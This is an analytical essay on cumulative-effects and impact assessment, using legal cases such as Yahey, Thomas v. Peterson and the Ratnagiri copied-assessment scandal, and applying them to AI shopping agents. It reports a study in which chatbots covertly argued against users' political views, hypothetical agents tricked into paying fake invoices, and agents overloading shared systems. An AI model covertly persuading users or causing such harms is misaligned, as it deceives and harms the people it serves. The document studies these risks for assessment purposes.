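The Blueberry River First Nations are an Indigenous community in north-eastern British Columbia. Treaty 8, which the Crown first signed with Indigenous nations in 1899, protects their right to hunt, fish and trap. Over several decades, the province approved gas wells, roads, pipelines and logging across their 38,000-square-kilometre territory, one permit at a time. By 2018, according to evidence in the court case that followed, 85% of the territory was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and 91% within 500 metres.

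In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the province had breached the treaty. McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights* explains that the community no longer had enough suitable land to exercise its rights. Justice Burke did not have to find any particular well or road unlawful. She found that the province had allowed extensive development "without assessing the cumulative impacts" (quoted in West Coast Environmental Law, 2021).

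The court gave the province six months to negotiate with the community on a system for managing cumulative effects. If they failed, the province would have to stop permitting new industrial activity in the territory, according to Hamilton and Ettinger (2021). The province did not appeal. A 2023 agreement between the two sides capped new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year.

*Yahey* depended on a treaty that protects a way of life, so its use elsewhere is limited. Most people who suffer from many small harms have no comparable right. For example, a restaurant association could not sue twelve AI companies merely because their agents' spare reservations had together made running a restaurant unprofitable.

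### Putting an authority in charge of the total

In a regional assessment, a public authority studies all the development in an area. In a strategic assessment, it studies a plan, programme or policy before anyone proposes individual projects under it. A 2001 EU directive requires strategic assessment of many public plans, for example in transport and energy. *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA* (2011) recounts that in 1973 a US federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to study its whole programme for a new type of reactor as well as each test facility.

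Duinker and Greig wanted Canadian governments to take over most cumulative assessment. The governments would draw each region's boundaries around a river basin or another natural area, state their assumptions about tipping points, and study several possible futures. Small projects would no longer need a cumulative study of their own. Project proponents would repay part of the cost of a regional study when they used its results.

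The authority might cap total withdrawals from the river at 60% of its flow, which leaves a margin of ten percentage points in case the fish are more sensitive than expected. The factory already takes 40%, so the power station could take 20%, or more if the factory agreed to use less.

The Supreme Court's objection in *Kleppe* applies here too, since a regional study has little to assess if nobody has a plan for the region. Duinker and Greig would use scenarios in place of a plan. The US government had done this for the Great Plains, where a task force described the effects of several possible rates of coal development.

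But a regional study changes little if no authority has to act on it. Specialists worked on a regional framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine, a sensitive area in southern Ontario, but nobody put it into practice. The 750-hectare cap in British Columbia is stronger because it limits what the province may permit.

### Twelve agents and one booking system

Suppose a city runs a website where people book swimming lessons, sports halls and vaccinations. It receives 100,000 requests an hour at its busiest and can handle 130,000. The shopping agent's developer estimates that the agent would add 4,000 requests an hour, or 4%. The developer treats anything under 5% as insignificant, so the agent passes. Eleven rivals apply the same threshold to their own agents, which also add 4% each, and those agents pass too. Together the twelve agents raise the peak to 148,000 requests an hour, which is more than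 the website can handle, so it fails.

A threshold for individual agents protects a shared system only if the threshold multiplied by the number of agents does not exceed the system's spare capacity. With twelve agents and 30% spare capacity, the threshold can be at most 2.5%. A 5% threshold would be safe for at most six agents.

Comparing the future with and without one agent does not reveal the problem. The same comparison would work for the river, where removing either project would save the fish. But if any one developer withdrew its agent, the other eleven would still add 44% and the system would still fail, so each developer could truthfully claim that its own agent made no difference. AI companies make a related argument when they count only the risk that their model adds to what rivals already offer.

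Once the system is overloaded, retries can push the load above the sum of the original requests. The site cannot answer 18,000 of the 148,000 requests an hour. If the agents send each of those three more times, they add 54,000 requests, for a total of 202,000. People who book by hand then have to compete with these retries.

### Failures that interact

Agents that work well alone can fail together in several ways, one of which is overload. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that makes spare reservations at every restaurant in town. Restaurants could cope if one user did this, but not if thousands did.

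Agents can also follow rules that each make sense alone but conflict when the agents interact. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together on a simulated road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, while models without this training failed in two. Testing either model only among drivers from its own country would probably not have revealed the problem.

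Another experiment they describe tested 15 language models on managing a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. The best models avoided a collapse in only 54% of cases.

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their failure rates are weak evidence about today's agents. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to have less trouble coordinating when they share a goal. They do not expect the same when agents have competing goals, because a more capable agent may just get more for its own user. Agents in the booking system have competing goals, since each is trying to get the same swimming lesson for a different person.

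Many agents also run on the same few models, so they may fail at the same time. Suppose each of the twelve agents has a 1% chance of malfunctioning on a given day and flooding the booking system. If the faults are independent, the chance that all twelve malfunction on the same day is 0.01¹², or practically zero. If all twelve use one model and the fault is in that model, the chance is 1%, and it would happen on three to four days a year on average. An assessor who didn't know which model each agent used could not tell these cases apart.

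### When a small average effect matters

A slight effect on each of millions of people is harder to notice than the failure of a city's booking system, and its importance is harder to judge.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested one such effect on 3,160 people in three US states who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The experiment measured how much a chatbot can influence people in ordinary use, although the persuasion was deliberate rather than a side effect.

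The covert arguments moved support for a monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. One reason was that 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy.

Among 10 million users, 1 percentage point is 100,000 people. But the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 370,000 people. The study analysed 2,566 people who completed the final survey, and it would have needed about 18,000 to distinguish a 1-point effect from zero. A developer that tests its agent on a few thousand users could easily miss an effect of this size.

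Whether the effect matters depends partly on its direction. In the experiment, supporters of a basic income heard arguments against it and opponents heard arguments for it, so in a referendum many of the changes would cancel out. A company that wanted a particular result would push everyone the same way. If half of all voters used its chatbot and 1% of those switched from no to yes, the yes side would gain half a percentage point and the no side would lose the same amount. That would change the outcome only if the no side had been ahead by less than one point. Velez and colleagues likewise conclude that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

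Financial losses don't cancel out like this. If shops steer the shopping agent towards more expensive goods and a user pays 50 cents too much, no other user gets that money. Assessors therefore need to look less at the direction of small losses and more at their total.

The experiment also gives little evidence that covert influence builds up. Users in the top third for openings in earlier conversations had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their opinions did not change more. Weekly surveys also showed no growing effect. More companies would mainly spread the persuasion to more people. If each person used only one of twelve chatbots, and each chatbot moved its own users by 1 point, the whole population would move by 1 point. By contrast, the twelve agents' loads add up to 48% because they all fall on the same system.

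### Who could measure the total for AI

In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) cites reviews showing that AI impact assessment lacks methods for anticipating indirect and cumulative effects. In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) examined 1,291 studies and found that only 11% of the environmental studies considered wider systemic effects. The share was 44% for studies of well-being, but more than half of the well-being studies were conceptual and contained no new measurements.

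It would be difficult for one regulator to track every total. Often an organisation already runs or monitors what the agents put under pressure, and it is better to start with that organisation.

| What is under pressure | Who could measure the total | What developers would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| A city's booking system | The city | Expected users and requests at the busiest hour |
| Restaurant tables | Booking platforms | A label on reservations that agents make |
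| Email inboxes | Email providers | A label on messages that agents send |
| Political opinion | An election authority or independent auditors | Access for repeated tests of what chatbots tell users |
| Customer service jobs | A national statistics office | The number of enquiries that agents handle |

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert attempts at political persuasion by regularly giving chatbots the same prompts and comparing the answers. This would not measure how many people changed their minds.

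To protect its booking system, the city would need a traffic forecast, the release date of each agent, how often each agent repeats a failed request, and which underlying model it uses. Competing companies have good reasons to keep this information private, as Canadian assessors found when they asked for other companies' plans.

Developers could instead report to the city in confidence, and the city could publish only the total. With twelve developers, none could work out another's figure from the total, but with only two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. In that case, the city might have to publish a range. Reporting to the city would also reduce the risk that rivals use shared plans to avoid competing.

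### Can a developer fairly answer for the total?

A developer cannot stop eleven rivals from releasing their agents. If the city admitted agents in order of arrival, the first seven would pass, adding 28% in total, but the city would have to refuse the eighth because it would bring the total to 32%. The eighth developer would bear the whole burden although its agent is no worse than the others. Companies would also have a reason to release their agents before they had finished testing them.

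But each developer can foresee that others will release similar agents, and earns money by using a system the city pays for. It seems fair to make developers responsible for their own share and for giving the city accurate figures. The city would be responsible for the total, because only it can set a limit that applies to everyone.

The city could allow each agent 2.5% of the capacity. Each developer would have to cut its requests by three-eighths, perhaps by checking for free places less often. Equal shares would be unfair if one developer had ten times as many users as another, so the city might instead divide the capacity in proportion to their users. It could also expand the system and charge the developers. If the extra capacity cost $240,000 a year, each of the twelve would pay $20,000.

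A developer can do part of this work before any authority asks for it. The shopping agent's developer knows that its agent adds 4%, and it can count its main competitors from public announcements. It can then multiply 4% by twelve, without any confidential data, and see that the booking system is likely to fail. The developer could then warn the city before release and program the agent to wait longer between attempts whenever the system slows down.

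## Project boundaries, baselines and alternatives

Before measuring anything, an assessor must decide where the project ends, what to compare it with and which other options to study. Any of these choices can determine the result. If the shopping agent's developer treats every new feature as a separate product, compares each one only with rivals' agents and considers no other design, the developer may find nothing to report, however carefully it tests.

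### Splitting a project

Lawyers use the term "segmentation" for splitting one project into several. If each part has only a minor effect, each can receive its own finding of no significant impact, and nobody writes a full environmental impact statement.

In 1981 the US Forest Service approved a gravel road to reach timber in a roadless part of an Idaho national forest. The environmental assessment covered only the road. The Forest Service then wrote a separate assessment for each timber sale, and none considered the combined effects. A lower court accepted this, saying that a joint study would require "needless speculation". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) and ordered a single impact statement for the road and the sales.

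In *Thomas v. Peterson*, the court reasoned that the timber sales could not proceed without the road, and that "the road would not be built but for the contemplated timber sales". The Forest Service could not easily call the sales speculative, because one of its own officials had written, in a letter the court cited, that upcoming sales depended on early completion of parts of the road.

The court applied the "connected actions" test from the 1978 regulations. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without another, or if both were parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification. Courts also asked whether a part had independent utility, meaning it would be worth building even if nobody built the rest.

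In the U.S. Court of Appeals case *Delaware Riverkeeper Network, et al v. FERC* (2014), the gas company failed both tests. It upgraded almost 200 miles of pipeline in four projects between 2010 and 2013, and FERC reviewed each one separately. According to the opponents, the third project cleared 265 acres of forest and the four together cleared 628, so a study of the third alone covered about 42% of the clearing.

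FERC argued that each project stood alone because the company had sold its extra capacity under separate contracts. The court answered that, by that reasoning, a company could split a pipeline into hundred-yard pieces as long as it found a buyer for each. The gas passed through all the new sections, so no customer used only one of them. The projects also depended on each other financially. The first added 350,000 units of capacity a day with about 130 miles of pipe, while the third added 636,000 with only 40 miles because it built on the earlier work. By the time the court told FERC to reconsider, the company had finished all four projects.

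The judges stressed the timing, and would have been more willing to treat the first and third projects as independent if the first had entered service ten years before the third. They also distinguished a 1987 case about widening a motorway in Maryland. Every section of a road network helps traffic on the others, so if mutual benefit were enough to join projects, no road could count as independent.

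Both decisions relied on the 1978 regulations, which no longer apply. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court also acknowledged a "gray area" in defining an agency's action, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains. Because of the deference courts now owe agencies, FERC could probably defend separate reviews more easily today.

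### The European rule against splitting

Ireland's thresholds ignored location and made it easy to split projects. In the European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Commission pointed to the Burren, a limestone landscape in western Ireland where landowners had cleared 59 sites covering 256 hectares in total. The sites averaged just over four hectares and the threshold was 100, so none of them required assessment.

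The Irish forestry rule was better because it added up everything one applicant had planted on adjacent land within three years. But several developers could still plant neighbouring plots of just under 70 hectares each without an assessment. Ireland objected that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. The European Court of Justice replied that the Commission did not need to show this, because the wording of the law allowed projects with significant combined effects to escape assessment.

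The dispute continued after the ruling. On June 4, 2026, the European Commission announced a new case against Ireland over peat extraction, one of the activities at issue in 1999 (*Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice*, 2026).

In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the CJEU considered a single proponent, the city of Madrid, which was rebuilding almost all of its inner ring road and had divided the work into 15 projects. Only one involved a stretch longer than five kilometres, the length at which regional law required an assessment. The city denied trying to avoid the EIA directive and said the work would reduce congestion. The court held that expected benefits do not remove the need for an assessment, and that a developer may not avoid the directive by splitting up a project. It left the Spanish court to decide whether the 15 projects should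 be assessed together, based on how close, similar and interdependent they were.

The European rule can apply to projects that pass the American test of independent utility. A tunnel between two of Madrid's bridges might pass because it would be useful even if the city never built the next tunnel, but fifteen such tunnels can still have a significant effect together.

### Is an AI agent one project?

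The shopping agent consists of a model, tools such as a payment service, and permissions such as the right to spend without asking. The agent can't work without the model, so a study of the agent has to include the model. But the company would have built the model anyway, to write software and answer questions, so it can reasonably study the model separately first. The payment service and the right to spend belong in the agent's study because they have no purpose without the agent.

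Testing an agent's permissions only one at a time can miss a harm completely. Suppose criminals email the agent's users 5,000 fake invoices a week. If the agent can both read email and make payments, and it mistakes 2% of the fakes for real bills, it will pay 100 of them a week. A developer that tested each permission alone would find no losses, because an agent that can only read email can't pay the invoices, and one that can only make payments never sees them.

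Anthropic's four incidents also came from a combination: instructions to attack a target and an unnoticed internet connection.

The parts may also belong to different companies. If a retailer rents the model and adds the payment tool, the retailer creates the combination and should assess it, drawing on the developer's test results. The assessment should cover any permission the company has already decided to add, even one it plans to switch on months after launch. In the pipeline case, FERC was at fault because it knew about the other projects while it reviewed the third. Changes that nobody had planned at launch need a later reassessment.

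### Three baselines for the same marsh

Suppose the marsh had 200 pairs of birds in 1950, before farmers drained the land around it. It has 40 pairs today and would have 30 in twenty years even without the invented road. If the road still removes 12 pairs, 18 will remain.

| Baseline | Pairs in the baseline | Pairs in twenty years with the road | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 18 | 22 pairs, or 55% |
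| Twenty years from now, without the road | 30 | 18 | 12 pairs, or 40% |
| The healthy marsh of 1950 | 200 | 18 | 182 pairs, or 91% |

The future without the road is the right baseline for measuring the road's effect. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because it is a forecast. If a consultant predicts that the marsh will dry out completely even without the road, the road's estimated effect after twenty years falls to zero. Today's count is harder to dispute, but using it as the baseline overstates the road's effect.

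The 1950 count shows how depleted the colony already is, but it can't measure the road's effect because farmers caused most of the decline since then. A proponent could misuse the count by dividing the 12 pairs by 200 and reporting a loss of only 6%.

Since 2014 the European directive has required developers to describe both the present state of the environment and how it would probably develop without the project. Readers can then see how much the assessment's result depends on that forecast.

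A proponent may also try to set the baseline at the level its permits allow. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010), an oil refinery near Los Angeles planned to run its boilers harder. The air quality district treated the extra pollution as part of the baseline because the boilers' existing permits allowed it. The California Supreme Court ruled that the district had to use the boilers' actual emissions instead. Against that baseline, the increase in nitrogen oxides was several times the district's threshold of 55 pounds a day.

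Developers could make the same mistake with an agent's permissions. Suppose users let the shopping agent spend up to $1,000 a month, but it spends $150 on average. A developer that compared a new version's spending with the $1,000 limit would find no increase even if average spending rose to $600.

### Marginal risk

AI developers often compare what people can do with a new model to what they can already do with other models, search engines or books. They call the added risk marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommended this comparison for models that anyone can download. The paper found that much of the research on their dangers had not made the comparison, so it could not show whether releasing them increased the risk.

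The case for counting only marginal risk can be set out in steps:

- A developer is responsible for the difference that its release makes.
- If a comparable system is already available, most of the harm would happen without the release.
- The release therefore adds little harm.
- Strict safeguards make a product slower, more expensive or less useful.
- A developer should therefore need strict safeguards only against harm that existing systems do not already make possible.

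This is most convincing for misuse. If a criminal can already get working instructions for a fraud from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little risk.

For side effects, the second step depends on what users would otherwise do. Suppose that without the shopping agent, six million of its users would choose a rival's agent with the same error rate, and four million would do their own shopping. The release would then add about 800 unwanted acts a week, minus any mistakes those four million people would have made themselves. A developer that assumed everyone would switch to the rival would report no added unwanted acts.

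A US appeals court rejected an assumption of this kind in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau had approved four coal leases in Wyoming and claimed that refusing them would not reduce emissions, because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. The judges found this contrary to basic economics, because less coal from Wyoming would raise prices and some power stations would then burn less coal.

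A more general objection is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose each developer may release an agent up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After ten releases at the limit, the newest agent would be 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰), even though no developer had broken the rule. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called a similar problem "shifting baselines". Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated the long decline.

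Defenders of marginal risk can reply that one company's restraint would not remove the riskier agents already on sale, and might send its users to a less careful rival. This is a fair point about a single decision, but it doesn't justify leaving the total risk out of the developer's study, since the developer can publish the total and still argue that its own share is small. Extra suppliers also make the harm harder to reverse, because a regulator that wants to withdraw a dangerous agent has to stop every company selling an equivalent.

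A fixed baseline would reveal the compounding. If every developer had to compare its agent with the market on the same past date, the tenth agent in the example would show an increase of about 160%, instead of the 10% in the marginal comparison. Developers could report both figures.

### When a rival releases first

Several developers have included rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. They revise these documents often, so the dates matter:

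- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Anthropic's policy of 2025 said that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. A rewritten policy of February 2026 made more of its plans depend on competitors. Anthropic undertook to delay development if it was ahead of them and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.
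- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that whether the company adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had no need of a separate clause. It reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model can't do this if a rival's model already enables the same thing.

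These policies deal with catastrophes, so they would not govern how carefully the shopping agent handles money, but a developer could apply the same reasoning to ordinary side effects. OpenAI's version partly addresses the objection about rising baselines, because it requires the company to consider the overall risk and tell the public. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether a rival's system is comparable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. An independent body could make that decision more credibly.

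### The duty to consider not building

NEPA requires agencies to compare a project with alternatives, including taking no action. The text as amended by Congress in 2023, which the NRC (the US nuclear regulator) reproduces, requires "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's "purpose and need". The analysis must cover the negative environmental effects of not going ahead. For the invented road, these would include the noise and fumes of the lorries still driving through the town.

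The agency's statement of purpose determines which alternatives it has to study. If the purpose is "to build a road that takes lorries out of the town", the agency can dismiss a ban on heavy lorries without studying it, but it would have to study the ban if the purpose were "to halve the number of lorries in the town".

Courts have disagreed about how far an agency may adopt the applicant's goal when choosing which alternatives to study. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), a freight company wanted a cargo hub at the airport in Toledo, Ohio. An appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration study only two options in depth, approving the hub and doing nothing, because airports in other cities would not serve the goal of a hub in Toledo. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), an Illinois town wanted a reservoir to supply itself and a neighbouring water district.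 The Corps considered only single sources large enough for both. Another appeals court ruled that the Corps should have considered whether two smaller sources would be enough.

Members of Congress have tried to settle the question in the applicant's favour. According to the House Natural Resources Committee (2021), a 2021 bill would have required alternatives to "meet the goals of the applicant", but the 2023 amendments do not include that phrase. The SPEED Act would require purpose statements to reflect the sponsor's goals. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the bill, says this would stop agencies from "rewriting proposals into smaller or different projects".

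An agency wastes its time if it studies an option that nobody could carry out, but an option that a company can't carry out may be open to someone else. For example, a town council can ban lorries even though a freight company can't, and the council may never consider a ban if the study leaves it out.

A comparison of alternatives also has to come before the decision. This timing is part of the dispute in *Department of the Air Force v. Prutehi Guahan*, which the US Supreme Court heard on October 7, 2026. KGOU's *Supreme Court hears case about military waste disposal in Guam* (2026) reports that the Air Force destroys old munitions on Guam by blowing them up. The Air Force applied to the island's government to renew its hazardous-waste permit, and a local group sued because it had not completed a NEPA review first. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of the Air Force v. Guahan*, the questions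 for the Court are whether opponents can challenge such an application immediately and whether NEPA applies before the Air Force submits it.

The Ninth Circuit had ruled for the group. It reasoned that an agency applies for a waste permit after deciding what to do, so the permit process includes no study of alternatives, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court Poised to Opine on Threshold for Administrative Procedure Act Review*. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reported that the justices seemed reluctant at the hearing to block the lawsuit merely because the permit was still pending. They had not ruled by early December.

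An AI developer can make the same timing mistake. Once it has announced a launch date and signed contracts with retailers, it is unlikely to seriously consider cancelling the release, even if its study lists that option.

### Options for the shopping agent

The shopping agent's developer could define its purpose as "shopping without interruptions". That would rule out confirmation requests before anyone had tested them. A purpose such as "helping people buy what they want in less time" would allow more options.

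Suppose that 16 of the agent's 20 serious acts each week are purchases and four are emails. The agent makes 20 million purchases a week, and 5% of them cost more than $200 or take a user's spending for the day above $200. A limit of $200 on each purchase would stop 12 of the 16 harmful ones, but the agent would split the other four into smaller payments. If the agent instead asked users to confirm the purchases in that 5%, they would refuse 14 of the 16, and each request would take them ten seconds.

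| Option | Serious acts left each week | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | 20 | No extra cost to users |
| No release | None from this agent | Users do their own shopping or choose a rival's agent |
| $200 limit on each purchase | 8 | Users have to make larger purchases themselves |
| Confirmation before every purchase | 6 | 20 million requests, or about 56,000 hours of users' time a week |
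| Confirmation once a day's spending passes $200 | 6 | 1 million requests, or about 2,800 hours a week |
| Launch to 100,000 users | 0.2, or one every five weeks | The other 9.9 million users have to wait |

On these assumptions, asking users to confirm purchases only above a daily total prevents as many serious acts as asking them to confirm every purchase, and takes a twentieth as much of their time. A developer that compared only "release" and "no release" would not discover this. The advantage might be larger in practice, because people who see fewer requests are more likely to read them.

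None of the purchase controls would stop the four harmful emails, so the developer would need another measure for those, such as a delay before sending that lets the user cancel. The small launch reduces every kind of harm, but only while it stays small. It also gives the developer evidence from real use. In ten weeks, 100,000 users would generate 20 million actions and about 200 unwanted acts, far more evidence than a laboratory test of 10,000 actions.

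The no-release option needs the same care as the others. Some people who are blind or have limited use of their hands may find the agent much easier to use than a shop's website, and they would lose that help. The developer should also estimate how many users would turn to rivals' agents and how often those agents make mistakes before it claims that cancelling the launch would prevent all 20 serious acts or none of them.

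## How assessments come to understate harm

An assessor can draw sensible boundaries, choose a fair baseline, compare real alternatives, and still report too little harm. Sometimes this is because the assessor invented data, but more often it is because they used methods that were unlikely to detect much harm or sincerely expected things to go well.

### Fraud, selective method and optimism

Suppose the marsh would lose 12 pairs of birds to the invented road, but the transport department's consultant reports a loss of only four. The consultant may have made up the bird counts without visiting the marsh, which is fraud. Or the consultant may have counted in September, knowing that most of the colony had already left. This is selective method, because the counts are accurate but the consultant chose a date that would give a low total. Or the consultant may sincerely believe that culverts will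 save eight pairs because similar culverts worked at a drier site.

An inspector can expose the invented counts by visiting the marsh, and fines or the loss of a licence can deter other consultants from inventing theirs. But an inspection in September would confirm the September count. To prevent consultants from choosing favourable dates, the authority has to fix the survey dates before anyone starts counting. Neither measure would correct the consultant's faith in culverts. That requires records of how culverts have performed elsewhere.

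Enríquez de Salamanca (2017), in *Stakeholders' manipulation of Environmental Impact Assessment*, distinguishes bias, which is unavoidable because everyone who takes part has interests, from manipulation, which is an illegitimate attempt to alter the decision. Authorities should try to understand and reduce bias, but they should not tolerate any manipulation. People usually accuse developers of manipulation, but Enríquez de Salamanca notes that anyone involved may try it. Opponents of the road could count migrating birds that only rest at the marsh as birds that breed there. A rival of the shopping agent's developer could likewise pay for a test designed to make the agent look dangerous.

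### When the proponent hires the consultant

Indian mining companies have to hire and pay the consultants who write their assessments. Human Rights Watch (2012) found that these assessments often contained the only data officials had, since no public body carried out a comparable study. Sujeetkumar Dongre of the Centre for Environmental Education in Goa said that the laboratories were "obliged to say what the companies want".

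*Deciding over nature* (Williams and Dupuy, 2016), a study of corruption in environmental assessment, reports that Guatemalan mining companies pay their consultants in two parts. The first covers the cost of the work and the second covers wages. Companies often delay or never make the second payment, so a consultant who reports serious harm risks losing those wages.

The proponent's choice of consultant can distort the result even if every consultant is honest. Suppose five consultants would sincerely predict that the marsh will lose 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 pairs because of the road, and the average, 12, is correct. If the department knows their earlier work and hires the one who usually predicts the least harm, the study will predict a loss of six pairs, half the true number. If the authority picked one of the five at random, the predictions would be right on average.

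An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how the pollution auditors of working factories were chosen, paid and checked. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to record emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. The auditors also measured existing pollution, which is easier to recheck than the forecasts in an environmental impact assessment.

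Requiring consultants to hold a licence does less to change their incentives. Williams and Dupuy interviewed 16 people involved in environmental assessment in Albania, where the ministry may revoke an expert's licence after three poor studies in a row. It had rarely, if ever, done so. In the Czech Republic of the early 1990s, companies could pay to use the good names of state-certified experts.

Williams and Dupuy also list opportunities for bribery at each stage. A company might pay an official to decide that a project needs no study, or pay a consultant to ignore an effect. In Peru, mining company staff reportedly sneaked into the ministry with flash drives and helped officials edit the studies. Williams and Dupuy acknowledge that research on such corruption is still very limited, so their list shows where it could happen but not how common it is.

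Most AI developers have their own employees test their models instead of hiring a consultant. An employee who finds a serious problem a week before launch may have to tell a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Outside testers are more independent, but they also have something to lose if they rely on the developer for early access to its next model.

### The Indian mine with a Russian forest

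In 2005 the company Ashapura Minechem submitted an assessment for a 100-hectare bauxite mine in Ratnagiri, a district on India's tropical west coast. It described the main bird habitat near the site as "the spruce forests and the forests of mixed spruce and birch". These trees grow in places like Norway and Russia. The environment ministry approved the mine in December 2006.

Mint's *Are the Govt green clearances Farce?* (2007) reported that an Indian legal group obtained the assessment under the country's freedom of information law and sent it to E-Law, an international network of environmental lawyers. E-Law found that large parts came from a 2004 assessment of a bauxite mine in northern Russia. The later assessment gave the summer peak for minerals in an Indian river as 452.95 milligrams per litre, the same figure the earlier one gave for a Russian river. Rob Hounsome, who wrote the Russian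 study, confirmed the copying.

The Indian consultant replied that assessments have the same structure all over the world. He said he had described the vegetation after inspecting the site, but couldn't remember when. Ashapura said it had submitted a new assessment in July 2006, but the ministry said it had relied only on the original. By then officials had also used the copied assessment for a public hearing in the village. The Delhi High Court had relied on it too, when it ruled for the company in a dispute over the delay.

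The ministry admitted that it had not checked the facts independently. Its expert committees had little time to do so. Human Rights Watch found that they sometimes considered 20 mining projects in one day, or one every 24 minutes in an eight-hour day. From 2006 to 2008 the ministry approved 587 new mining projects and rejected ten.

Human Rights Watch could not tell what motivated the copying. Companies may have looked for consultants who would find no problems, or the consultants may have been lazy or assumed that clients wanted good news. In Goa, though, false statements helped companies avoid specific legal requirements more often than careless mistakes would. A company that reported no forest on its land did not need a forest permit, and one that reported no stream avoided a ban on mining within 50 metres of its banks.

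In February 2008, Business Standard's *Environmental farce* complained that the authorities had not even considered acting against the firms responsible for such reports. But in a later case, members of an expert committee visited the site of a planned coal power station in Karnataka and, according to Deccan Herald, found that the company had concealed facts, including the location of a wildlife sanctuary. Down To Earth's *Ministry revokes coastal clearance* reported that the ministry cancelled the plant's environmental clearance and then its permission for a coal wharf.

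### Hiding harm without false data

A consultant can make harm look small without inventing anything, most simply by choosing a narrow study area. One assessment in south Goa reported no water source in the mine's "core zone" and so did not consider groundwater further. Farmers in the same area told Human Rights Watch that nearby mines had broken into the water table and destroyed the springs they depended on. The rules can also be too narrow. Down To Earth's *Licence to pollute* (2008) criticised a bauxite mine's assessment, which had to cover air pollution from the mine but not from its lorries.

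The season of a survey can hide harm in the same way. For the Meghare bauxite mine, the baseline in the Maharashtra Pollution Control Board's *Executive Summary* (2026) uses air, noise and water measurements from October to December 2024, just after the monsoon, when wells are usually full. These measurements can't show how close the wells come to running dry in May, when a small further drop would matter most. Fieldwork costs money, so surveying a single season doesn't prove bad faith, but an authority that wants to protect wells should ask for dry-season figures.

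Consultants can also make predictions too vague for any measurement to prove wrong. In a 48-page report on a mine in south Goa, one laboratory gave local communities less than two pages and concluded that "Community identity will also improve". It used identical conclusions for another mine. A useful prediction would be, for example, that the water level in the village wells will fall by no more than 50 centimetres in May.

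Assessments also commonly rely on unproven mitigation. On one day in 2009, India's expert committee for mining recommended eight projects for approval. For each, it listed the public's objections in a sentence and noted that the company had promised to address them, without saying how. The international sample that Singh and colleagues studied suggests that assessments in other countries also rely on untested promises.

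Averaging can hide severe local harm. Suppose a mine raises dust by 100 micrograms per cubic metre within one kilometre and has no effect farther away. A study area with a radius of 10 kilometres is 100 times as large, so the average increase across it is only one microgram. People in a village within the first kilometre still breathe the full 100. The same circle might be too small to include a river that the mine pollutes 15 kilometres downstream, so an assessor needs a different study area for each effect.

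Finally, an assessor can bury a serious finding in a very long report. A court may accept a finding on page 2,400 as disclosed, even though few people will have read that far.

### Defensive length and honest bad news

American agencies often write long statements for a different reason. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, explains that they add pages, sometimes thousands, to protect themselves from lawsuits. An agency that fears being sued over an omission will include even trivial effects, so it has little wish to hide anything. But the one serious effect is as hard for readers to find as it would be if the agency had meant to hide it.

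The extra pages may not protect agencies much in court. According to Saren, courts have consistently cared more about clear and sound analysis than about length. More than half of the NEPA lawsuits against the US Forest Service alleged that it had wrongly failed to prepare an assessment or a full statement, and a longer statement on another project does not help defend against that claim.

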